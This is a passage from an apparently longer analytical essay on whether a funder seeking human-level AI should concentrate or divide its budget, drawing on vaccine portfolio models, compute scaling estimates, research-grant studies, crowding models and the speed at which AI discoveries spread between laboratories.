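In their online appendix, Ahuja and colleagues ranked the vaccine candidates by how much each would add to the chance of at least one success. The best single candidate, an inactivated-virus vaccine, gave 29%, and the second brought the total to 48%. The second was a viral-vector vaccine in the last phase of trials, chosen even though another inactivated-virus vaccine had just as good a chance individually. Ten candidates gave 82%, but would have given about 93% if they had been independent. Thirty gave 89%, close to the 90% limit set by the chance that no vaccine was feasible.

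Ahuja and colleagues recommended portfolios of 27 vaccine candidates for the United States, 21 for Britain and 12 for Chile. The 27th-ranked candidate adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of at least one success. They recommended so many because several successful vaccines would give a country more doses sooner. A second route to human-level AI would be worth much less once the first had worked, so these portfolios are too large for a funder who needs only one success.

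A bigger difference is that in the vaccine model, a candidate's chance of success doesn't depend on how much the country spends on it. The money buys factory capacity, so a country loses nothing by buying half as much from each of twice as many candidates. An AI funder's money pays for the research itself, so a project with half the budget has a lower chance of success. The model is therefore a good guide to which projects to combine but a poor one to how thinly to spread a budget. Even so, halving the American budget in the model reduced the best number of candidates only to 18.

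Ahuja and colleagues also tried a version in which candidates in the same subcategory were more likely to fail together, while each candidate's own chance of success stayed the same. Countries did best by adding candidates. Correlation usually makes extra projects less useful, but here countries could avoid it by buying different kinds of vaccine. That wouldn't have protected them against a greater risk that no vaccine would work.

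Several COVID-19 vaccines succeeded, including those on the new RNA platform. By early 2021, only one candidate with substantial investment had definitely failed, although others were behind on manufacturing. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been luck, or that they may have underestimated either the chance of success or the correlation between candidates. One pandemic isn't enough to tell which, because a run of successes could occur if every candidate was good, or if they shared a risk that happened to turn out well. Ahuja and colleagues also note that diversification turned out not to be critical, but that nobody could have known this beforehand.

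### How alike the leading AI projects are

The four levels also apply to AI. Human-level AI may be out of everyone's reach by the deadline. A broad method, such as training large networks on text, may be inadequate. A particular version of the method may have a flaw, or a laboratory may manage its work badly.

Goertzel thinks the leading laboratories all use the same method. In Fast Company's *The AI industry’s massive bet on transformer models may not be enough*, he says that the commercial industry is betting everything on copying GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, and that "all these LLMs are kind of doing about the same thing". Nearly all LLMs (large language models) are transformers, a type of neural network that learns by predicting text. Goertzel's main objection is that they don't keep learning after training. Unlike a person, who remembers yesterday's mistake, a model starts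 each new conversation with the same internal settings as before. According to Fast Company, the present method is also so expensive that laboratories have little left to invest seriously in anything else.

Goertzel has spent decades on a rival design, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he also qualifies it. He says researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, are exploring networks that could learn continually, and he credits DeepMind with great diversity among its staff. He also told Info-Tech Research Group that progress is "quite amazing" and looks like the last few years before a breakthrough to AGI.

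The opposing argument is that laboratories have converged on this method because it works. Fast Company reports that they are still getting more capable models by adding computing power and data, though at a rising price. Asked whether AI could build a company worth $1 billion, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said "I think we've achieved AGI" (Fortune, 2026). Few AI researchers accept that test as a definition of AGI, so his remark adds little to the much stronger evidence of steady gains.

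Laboratories might also change course if the gains stopped. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten expected the big companies to take more interest in continual learning if scaling began to yield less. Another replied that a network trained to imitate people can't be turned into a continual learner later, because a continual learner has to learn that way from the start. If the second reader is right, a laboratory that waits for the present method to fail will have to start over, and a funder with a deadline has more reason to pay for an alternative now.

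Similarity between projects matters less when their shared method is more likely to be sound. Suppose five laboratories use the same method, and each has an independent 50% chance of success if the method is sound. The funder can afford one more laboratory, which could use the same method or an unrelated one with only a 10% chance of success. If the shared method has an 80% chance of being sound, there is already a 77.5% chance that at least one of the five succeeds. A sixth laboratory using the same method would add 1.3 percentage points, and one using the unrelated method would add 2.3. If the shared method has a 95% chance of being sound, a sixth laboratory using it would add 1.5 points, and one using the unrelated method would add 0.8.

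The two choices are equally good when the shared method has about an 89% chance of being sound, so someone can be quite optimistic about language models and still prefer to spend additional money on something else. The figure depends on the other guesses. For example, if there were only two existing laboratories, a third of the same kind would be worth much more.

### The laboratories funded in 2026 to try something else

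Investors did put large sums into alternatives in 2026. SPRIND (2026), the German government's agency for breakthrough innovation, listed three European companies that raised some of the money: AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence. Flapping Airplanes, in San Francisco, raised $180 million in January and $1 billion in October (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Together the four companies have raised nearly $4 billion.

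| Laboratory | Money raised | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, Paris | Over $1 billion | World models, which learn to predict how their surroundings change |
| Ineffable Intelligence, London | $1.1 billion | Agents that learn by acting in simulated worlds |
| Recursive Superintelligence, London | $650 million | AI that improves itself, to judge by the name |
| Flapping Airplanes, San Francisco | $1.18 billion | Training AI with less data and computing power |

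The funder can find out how different these projects are by asking, for each one, what would make both it and the language models fail.

Ineffable Intelligence offers the clearest contrast. Its founder, David Silver, argues that language models can't reach superintelligence because they only recombine what people have already written. According to *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026), he wants agents to discover things no human has written down by using reinforcement learning, which means learning from the results of their own actions. If language models fail because they run out of human knowledge to learn from, Ineffable's chances improve, which is close to the case where only one approach is right.

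The contrast isn't complete, because the leading laboratories also use reinforcement learning to improve their language models after training them on text. Four of Ineffable's six new cofounders worked at Google DeepMind, and three of those four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a system that reached grandmaster level at the computer game StarCraft II. If reinforcement learning in simulated worlds teaches skills that don't carry over to the real one, the team's shared experience won't protect the company from that failure.

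Flapping Airplanes gives less protection against a flaw in language models. One of its founders told Bloomberg that demand for AI would outpace the supply of chips and data, and the company has been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. It plans to sell other companies technology that makes AI cheaper. If the present method could reach human-level AI but costs too much, lowering the cost could be decisive. If the method can't get there at any price, cheaper training helps only if it comes from a different way of learning.

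It is hard to say whether Recursive Superintelligence would fail for the same reasons as a language-model project. A system that improves itself could start from something other than a language model, but if it starts from one, it may inherit the same flaws. AMI Labs, the company of the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, differs more clearly because it aims to predict what will happen in a physical scene rather than to predict text. But a world model, which makes such predictions, is like a language model in that it is usually a neural network trained on a great deal of data.

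All four projects would probably fail if human-level AI needs something other than neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network by tracing its errors backwards. They also depend on investors who are excited about AI, and Constantin and Stanciuc report that Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes have no products. A collapse in AI investment could therefore end several of the four at once.

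Dasgupta and Maskin's argument is consistent with investors funding such companies. An investor with stakes in several laboratories gains when any of them succeeds, and so has more reason than any single laboratory to fund a variety of approaches. GV, the venture-capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, invested in Flapping Airplanes while Alphabet also owned DeepMind.

A funder can also require projects to take different approaches. SPRIND required applicants to its Next Frontier AI Challenge to promise at least a tenfold improvement in something important, such as data efficiency, energy use or the ability to learn continually. Of the ten teams it chose in July 2026, some are working on world models for robots, others on systems that adapt with every interaction, and others on AI for streams of measurements. One approach is to train a model on the internal settings of other neural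 networks in order to make language models more efficient. This is unusual, but it is still useful only if language models are worth making more efficient.

Some of the money has gone to research further from the mainstream. Goertzel writes in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that the Astera Institute has committed more than $1 billion to AGI research under Dileep George, whose earlier company Google's parent bought. He finds Astera's mission statement very close to arguments from his own OpenCog circle. If he is right, Astera may be a better hedge than some of the new companies against language models failing, though not against human-level AI being out of everyone's reach for now.

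## How large a serious attempt has to be

The new laboratories that hope to replace language models have raised up to about $1.2 billion each. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the money and computing power going into AI. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training new models. If it does the same in 2026, research will get about $25 billion, a thousand times what Goertzel wanted in 2010 for five years of work.

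A serious attempt could work with less money than the leader spends. But if the minimum is anywhere near that figure, a funder with a few billion dollars can't afford even one serious project. The minimum depends on which parts of the work a small laboratory can do.

### Why ten small training runs don't add up to a large one

During a training run, a computer adjusts a language model's many internal settings, called parameters, so that it predicts text better. The average error that remains is the loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the usual formula for it:

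L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training data. The first term, ε, is the error that no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the network and its data grow. A training run takes about 6 × p × d operations, so more compute allows a larger network, more data or both.

If a laboratory chooses the best mix of model size and training data, the removable part of the loss falls as a power of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 and cites an earlier study that found 0.154. With those exponents, a model trained on a tenth of the compute has 24% to 43% more removable loss. Ten laboratories with a tenth of the compute each would produce ten models with roughly the same extra loss, and having ten of them wouldn't reduce it.

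Restarting a search algorithm may produce a lucky run, but the final loss of a well-executed training run is fairly predictable. If human-level AI needs a larger training run than any of the ten projects can fund, all ten will fall short.

A small laboratory can't easily make up for having fewer chips by training for longer. With a tenth of a rival's chips, it would need two and a half years to match the rival's three-month run. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that the leading laboratories will reach that limit around 2027.

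### Improvements that show only at scale

New ideas also help more when the budget is large. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from an older type of network called an LSTM, made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

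That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew as the runs got larger. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these curves to the training budgets of 2023, about 10²² operations. They estimate that at that size, the switch to transformers improved training efficiency by a factor of 352. A better balance between network size and the amount of data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. The total is about 3,360. The first two changes, whose benefits both depend on scale, account for 88% of it when measured logarithmically. With only 10¹⁶ operations, all the progress of those years may have improved efficiency by a factor of about 20.

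So a small laboratory got much less out of the same published ideas. It may also overlook the next one, because an idea that matters a great deal at scale can look modest in a small experiment. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text and seem to save more compute in larger runs. Small experiments can also make an idea look more useful than it is at scale. In another of the paper's examples, filtering out poor training data helps in small runs, but one study found that it does harm in large enough ones.

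The 88% figure is much less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, and at less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, so the estimates for the largest runs extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also admit that nobody has put as much work into tuning large LSTMs as into tuning transformers. They didn't test the effect of better training data either, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the progress. Better data would explain why models kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. But it wouldn't necessarily help small laboratories, since OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

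### What a small team can find out

Discovering an idea has often taken little compute, even when using it took a lot. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the papers that introduced them. A limit equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit equal to the computing power of eight H100s, an Nvidia chip. The experiments that introduced the transformer ran on a single machine with eight older chips. At $3 an hour each, eight H100s cost about $210,000 a year.

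Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, and often the later, larger tests that showed which ideas kept working. The compute used for a typical improvement has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical paper in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, which would cost $26 million a year at the same price. A laboratory with $1 billion could still afford that several times over.

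Small experiments are more informative than their reputation suggests, if researchers run them carefully enough. Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the unreliability of small experiments to hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training starts, such as how far to adjust the network at each step. Small networks are very sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result for a network with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for one with 134 million. Lourie and colleagues found no regular relation between network size and loss when they tried 4 settings at each size, but they found an accurate one when they tried 256, even though their smallest networks took less than an hour to train on one chip.

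Lourie and colleagues then tried the method on an old dispute about where in a transformer to put the layers that keep its internal numbers in a stable range. The field had taken nearly three years to settle it. They got the accepted answer using about as much compute as a handful of runs with a billion parameters, each of which takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million parameters.

The method's predictions held up for networks about ten times larger than the ones they were based on, but small errors grew quickly beyond that. Under one way of extending the curves, the losing design would overtake the winner at sizes that nobody had tested. The method also doesn't work for comparing sets of training data, which makes it less useful to a funder if better data is responsible for much of the progress.

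Most of a laboratory's research compute goes to experiments rather than to the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
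| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest goes to experiments, generating training data and models the company never releases. The estimates have wide margins of error, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if its video models are excluded. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected a similar pattern to continue, with a leading laboratory in 2027 using 35% of its compute for experiments and 20% for training runs.

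The part of the research budget that nobody can divide is therefore much smaller than the whole. In 2024, a laboratory with a tenth of OpenAI's research compute could have carried out all of OpenAI's final runs if it had needed no experiments to work out what to do. In practice, no laboratory is in that position. Even Z.ai and MiniMax, which could learn from the leaders, spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs.

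### The cost of division in months

A laboratory with less compute than the leader can reach the same size of run later, if its compute keeps growing. Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs grows g-fold each year, and that a laboratory has a share s of the leader's compute. It is then behind by

ln(1/s) / ln(g) years.

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a laboratory with half the leader's compute is about five and a half months behind, and one with a tenth is about eighteen months behind. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, now puts the growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, with a range of four- to sixfold. At fivefold, the delays shrink to about five and seventeen months.

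These delays are short because the leaders' budgets have been rising fast, and they apply to a small laboratory only if its own budget rises just as fast. A funder with a fixed annual budget gains only from better chips, and Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. The table compares the two cases. The middle column uses a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing.

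| Share of the leader's compute | Growth of 5-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 1.49-fold (constant budget) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| A fifth | 12 months | 21 months | 4 years |
| A tenth | 17 months | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |
| A hundredth | 2.9 years | 5 years | 11.5 years |

The middle column may soon be the most realistic. The largest laboratories have been growing partly by taking a rising share of the world's AI compute, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Within five years they would be using about 80% of the total, and after that they could grow only as fast as the total did.

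Whether a delay matters depends on the deadline. Suppose that a large enough run would produce human-level AI, and that an undivided laboratory would complete one at the end of 2030. Ten equal laboratories whose budgets grew at the fivefold rate would each complete one in the spring of 2032. A funder with a 2035 deadline would lose nothing by dividing the money and would gain nine more chances of finding a better approach. If the deadline were 2031, however, dividing the money would prevent any laboratory from completing a large enough run in time.

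A new laboratory that spent $1 billion on research compute in 2026 would have a twenty-fifth of OpenAI's likely total, which puts it two years behind at fivefold annual growth. Few new laboratories could spend $1 billion again the next year, let alone $5 billion.

The formula seems to overstate how far behind some small laboratories are. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by only four months since January 2026. Yet many of the companies that make them have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, or less. One likely reason is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several. If the factor is five, a tenfold gap in compute becomes twofold, and the delay the formula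 predicts falls from seventeen months to five.

But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from. If a funder divided the whole budget equally among ten laboratories, none of them would have such a model unless somebody else paid for it.

### What pooling would gain

The opposite policy is to put the whole budget into one project. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what the United States could do if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it spent on NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme, which was about 0.8%, or $244 billion a year today. The paper assumes three years of spending at that rate, with 80% going to hardware, chips whose performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, and a 100-day training run that uses 40% of the chips' top speed.

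The result is a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly two years ahead of the trend. This is about 6,000 times Berg and Ho's figure for GPT-4's run, 2.1 × 10²⁵. They describe it as some 10,000 times as large, but that ratio fits their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹, which also takes account of Nvidia's expected sales. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and Berg and Ho thought the government could arrange this by the end of 2027. They were less sure how long laboratories would need for intermediate tests before such a large jump.

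Companies have since outspent the Apollo programme without a national project. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, about four times Berg and Ho's figure. No known training run has yet reached 10²⁹ operations. The largest, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, though the leading laboratories have revealed little about their training compute since early 2025. By Berg and Ho's arithmetic, the largest known data centre, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, could do about 10²⁸ operations in 100 days.

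Much of the trillion dollars goes to running models for customers, to the systems that choose what people see on social media, and to cloud computing that thousands of other companies rent, rather than to training. The training money is spread over several laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. With Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory included, the total was probably still under half.

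The table uses those shares to estimate how much a merger would help. It relies on Epoch AI's central estimates of each laboratory's compute, including the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s for OpenAI, and assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Compute in one project, end of 2025 | Equivalent in H100s | Multiple of OpenAI's | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3.5 million | 2.0 | 5 months |
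| The same three with Google DeepMind and Meta | 6.1 million | 3.5 | 9 months |
| All working AI compute in the world | About 16 million | 9 | 17 months |

Berg and Ho reached a similar answer using a different method. They estimated that pooling, without extra money, would multiply the compute of the largest American project by four or five and move it forward by about a year. The estimates for individual laboratories are rough, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) warns that the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain. But even a large error would change the last column little, because doubling the compute gains only five months.

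A merged project could also stop serving customers and use all its chips for research. If half the compute currently goes to customers, this would gain it about another five months, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

A project gets these gains only once. Pooling brings the next few large runs forward, but afterwards the project has to grow by buying chips like everyone else. By the same arithmetic, splitting a laboratory at the top of the industry into two or three would delay each part by only five to eight months. Division seems more harmful for a funder with $1 billion a year, who is already well behind and whose budget may not grow.

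### What studies of research grants found

Outside AI, the evidence mostly favours smaller sums. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied university researchers in three disciplines who had grants from Canada's main council for natural sciences and engineering. Over four years, they counted each researcher's articles, total citations, citations to the most cited article, and highly cited articles. Researchers with more money did only slightly better, and they generally achieved less per dollar. Those who also had money from a second federal council were no more productive than those who didn't.

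Citations are a poor measure of the kind of new idea an AI funder might want. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) used a closer one in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*. They searched papers by recipients of Japanese life science and medicine grants since 1991, published before and after funding, for keywords that marked the start of a new topic. Researchers with larger grants tended to produce more of these keywords, but larger grants weren't the best value for the funder.

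Research groups don't seem to need many people either. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that earlier studies found a threshold of about five to eight members and no conclusive evidence of economies of scale. One of them, on Norwegian microbiology in the 1990s, found no correlation between a group's size and its productivity.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from a list of studies. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, who reviewed the literature in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (2019), wrote in Research Professional News that the results were not clear-cut and that many of the studies had conceptual problems. Funders also don't award large grants at random. If they give them to people who were already successful, a comparison of large and small grants partly measures differences between the recipients.

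There are better reasons to doubt that the results apply to training large models. A university usually pays its researchers' salaries and provides their offices, so a grant adds to a minimum that the university has already covered. Research papers also add up, since ten researchers with two good papers each have produced twenty good papers, but ten undersized language models don't add up to one that is large enough. And these studies cover grants that are tiny compared with a leading laboratory's budget, so they can't show what happens at $1 billion or $25 billion.

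Some sciences need concentrated money. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* mentions large telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers, which would be hard to fund with small grants. But astronomers at many universities can share one telescope, and many AI teams could share one set of chips for their experiments. The teams couldn't all use the chips for final training runs, though, because one run might occupy all of them for months.

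The grant studies are therefore a reasonable guide to the search for ideas, where a typical improvement has needed modest amounts of compute, but a poor guide to the final run. Funders can take some encouragement from these studies only if they think the missing ingredient is an idea rather than scale.

### The reply from small laboratories

All these costs assume training methods close to today's. They might not apply to a small laboratory that found a method that needs less data, as Flapping Airplanes is trying to do. By the usual formula, a network that learned as much from a tenth of the data would need a tenth of the operations, a saving equal to seventeen months of growth in training compute at recent rates. If it learned as much from a hundredth of the data, the saving would equal almost three years of growth. But a method can save data without saving compute, for instance by going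 over each example many times.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers some support for this reply. Past improvements may have favoured large budgets because laboratories were increasing their budgets and wanted ideas that would work well at scale. Researchers with smaller budgets might have found different ones. Epoch AI also accepts that a shortage of compute pushes laboratories towards riskier and more efficient methods, while a laboratory with a huge training run has more to lose if an experiment fails.

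Even so, Epoch AI doesn't expect small laboratories to innovate faster. It notes that modern language models built on transformers, the laws that relate loss to compute, and models that reason at length before answering all came from OpenAI and Google. Large laboratories can also copy a more efficient method and keep their lead. Such copying is a serious problem for an investor who needs the small laboratory to win, but it matters much less to a funder who only wants somebody to reach human-level AI. The method lowers the minimum size of a serious attempt for whoever uses it.

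The funder would still have to find out whether the method kept its advantage in larger runs. Lourie and colleagues could trust their predictions for networks about ten times larger than those they had trained, but a laboratory with a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute may have to predict further than that. Someone would have to pay for a larger test to find out whether the minimum had fallen.

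## Duplicated work and shared discoveries

When one laboratory finds a better training method, others can save years by copying it. But separate projects may not hear about the method, or may hear that it works without learning how. They may also unknowingly pay for the same experiments. However, teams that see less of each other's work are less likely to all drop a good idea because of one discouraging result.

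### Crowding inside a laboratory and across the field

Growth economists have a simple way to allow for repeated work. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, revised an earlier model because it predicted that a bigger research effort would permanently raise growth, which hadn't happened in industrialised economies. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, use a model of the revised kind, in which the rate of new discoveries is proportional to

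R^λ × A^φ

Here R is spending on research and A is the stock of existing ideas. Doubling spending doubles discoveries if the exponent λ is 1, but brings only 41% more if λ is 0.5. Jones and Williams call this smaller return the "stepping on toes" effect. It can occur when two researchers independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or when several firms race for the same patent.

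Whether an exponent below one favours dividing a budget depends on whether returns diminish with each project's spending or with the whole field's. The basic calculation used a square-root curve, with an exponent of 0.5, and favoured many small projects because it assumed that a project's returns depended only on its own spending. Jones and Williams instead assume that each firm has constant returns and that everyone's productivity falls as the whole field spends more. In their model, ten laboratories with a tenth of the budget each would get in each other's way just as much as ten departments of one laboratory.

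A formula that covers both cases is

total hazard = c × (x₁^a + x₂^a + … + xₙ^a)^b

where each x is one project's budget and c is a constant. Crowding inside a project makes a smaller than 1, and crowding between projects makes b smaller than 1. A single project's hazard rises as its budget to the power ab, so the two cases look the same until somebody divides the money. Dividing it equally among n projects multiplies the total hazard by n^((1 − a)b). The table uses an overall exponent of 0.5 throughout, and gives a single project its usual 63% chance.

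| Where the crowding happens | a | b | 1 project | 2 projects | 10 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside each project | 0.5 | 1 | 63% | 76% | 96% |
| Some of each | 0.71 | 0.71 | 63% | 68% | 80% |
| Across the whole field | 1 | 0.5 | 63% | 63% | 63% |

So a funder can't use an estimate of λ for a whole industry to justify dividing the money. Dividing it may even make the crowding worse, because a research director can tell two departments not to run the same experiment, while two independent laboratories may both run it and never find out.

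How much repetition lowers the chance of success depends on why it happens. Suppose one of 100 ideas will work, but nobody knows which, and the budget pays for 20 tests. One laboratory that never repeats a test has a 20% chance of finding the idea that works. Ten laboratories that each pick two ideas at random have a combined chance of 18%, because their choices seldom overlap. If all ten pick the same two fashionable ideas, their chance falls to 2%. Accidental repetition does more harm when the budget is large enough to test nearly every idea. With money for 100 tests, one laboratory is certain to find the idea that works, while ten that choose at random have a 65% chance.

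### How many researchers can work at once

A laboratory may also have more researchers than it can use. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, criticises growth models that assume any number of researchers can work usefully at the same time. Doubling the number of factories can at least double output because the new ones can copy the old ones, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing.

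Trammell suggests that useful research effort is limited either by the researchers and equipment or by the means of dividing up their work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. He calls these means "parallelization technology". One example is software that lets many AI agents work on one project.

One obstacle Trammell sees in AI research is that the larger a group is, the harder it is for its researchers to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they produce. If this difficulty depends on the size of each organisation, a funder could avoid it by dividing the budget. For example, if a laboratory can make good use of only 200 researchers and the budget pays for 1,000, five laboratories could employ them all, although the laboratories would still have to avoid repeating each other's work.

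The other obstacle is that some experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished. Twelve three-month experiments that each depend on the one before take three years, however much money the laboratory has, and ten laboratories would take just as long. The spare money could pay for a different series, but one laboratory could run that too.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than the difficulty of coordinating them has. His concern is a future in which AI suddenly multiplies the number of researchers. He also says hardly anyone has measured how many researchers can work usefully at once.

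Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports guesses that five current or former employees of leading AI companies made in March 2024. They considered what would happen if each employee had 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much thinking. They guessed, with great uncertainty, that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. If the speed of progress rises as a power of the amount of thinking, these guesses imply an exponent between 0.10 and 0.44.

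The researchers saw computing power for experiments as the main limit. One said there was already a backlog of experiments. Dividing a laboratory into ten wouldn't shorten that queue, because each part would get a tenth of the chips along with a tenth of the staff. But another researcher thought large companies lose a lot through poor communication and work of doubtful value. Smaller laboratories might avoid some of that loss.

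If one line of research has more people than it can use, the extra people could try another. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) worked out when they should. He imagined chemists who could look for a molecule's structure either by studying X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. Each chemist had a better chance with the photographs, so they all used them, and in Kitcher's example they still haven't found the structure.

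Suppose that the chance of success with method i rises with the number of chemists n who use it, as pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)). Here pᵢ is the most that the method could ever offer, and k measures how quickly extra people help. If at most one of the two methods can work, the best number of people to put on the first, out of a total of N, is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With 100 chemists, k = 0.05, and limits of 60% for the photographs and 30% for the models, 57 chemists should use the photographs and 43 should build models. Their combined chance of success is 83%, compared with 60% if all 100 use the photographs. With only 10 chemists, all of them should use the photographs, because even the tenth adds more to the chance of success there than the first would add by building models.

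Kitcher also considered methods that yield little until a critical mass of people work on them. The community should divide if fewer than half the chemists are enough to get everything possible out of either method, but if that takes all of them, they should all use the better one. Goertzel's argument for a single full-sized team fits the second case.

Kitcher's calculation is about the number of methods rather than the number of employers. A director could assign 43 chemists to the less promising method, but without a director, chemists have to volunteer for it. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens argues that science already encourages this through the priority rule, under which whoever makes a discovery first gets the credit and anyone close behind gets little or none. An ambitious chemist therefore has a reason to leave a crowded method for one with fewer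 rivals.

The rule probably doesn't spread people widely enough. Dasgupta and Maskin's two firms, which also gained only by producing the best result, chose projects that were too similar. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that Strevens's account neglects how news of a discovery spreads through a community, which affects who gets the credit. Temperament may also help spread people out. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that mavericks, who avoid what others have already tried, make the scientists who follow others more productive. In many fields a mixture of mavericks and followers did best.

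### How fast discoveries spread

Dividing a research budget among separate projects can greatly reduce the chance of success if they don't share what they find. Suppose that reaching human-level AI takes five discoveries, each of which depends on the one before. There is time for one round of attempts at each, and every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. One laboratory that can afford ten attempts per round has a 99.5% chance of making all five discoveries. If the same budget is split equally among ten laboratories, each can afford one attempt per round. If they share nothing, each has only a 3% chance of making all five, and the chance that at least one does is 27%. If they share every discovery as soon as they make it, their chance is again 99.5%.

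In practice, AI discoveries spread within months. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team produced a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It averaged about 80% on a standard set of test proteins, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have needed only half as much computing power to train. The team knew only the outline of DeepMind's design, because DeepMind didn't publish the exact architecture or training methods until the day the team's own paper came out.

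The same thing happened with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several laboratories had their own within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that training o1 took ten times as many.

Some of this speed may come from knowing that a thing is possible. Once one laboratory has a working system, its rivals can justify putting a large team on the same problem, even if they know little about how that system works. Ideas also spread when researchers gossip or change jobs. The leading laboratories learn from smaller ones too, particularly those that publish their models.

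Epoch AI cites a finding from other industries that when firms with similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. That is a substantial benefit, but copying isn't a substitute for doing research. A laboratory that learns of a new method still has to work out the details and train a new model, which might take another three months while the leader makes further progress.

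For a funder who only needs one success, a seven-month delay per discovery is far less serious than the complete secrecy in the five-step example. The delay would still matter if the deadline were two years away. Fast copying makes the projects more alike, so they are more likely to fail for the same reason.

AlphaFold 2 and o1 were successes, so their makers had good reason to announce them, but rivals had no comparable way to learn which experiments had failed.

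### Dead ends that nobody reports

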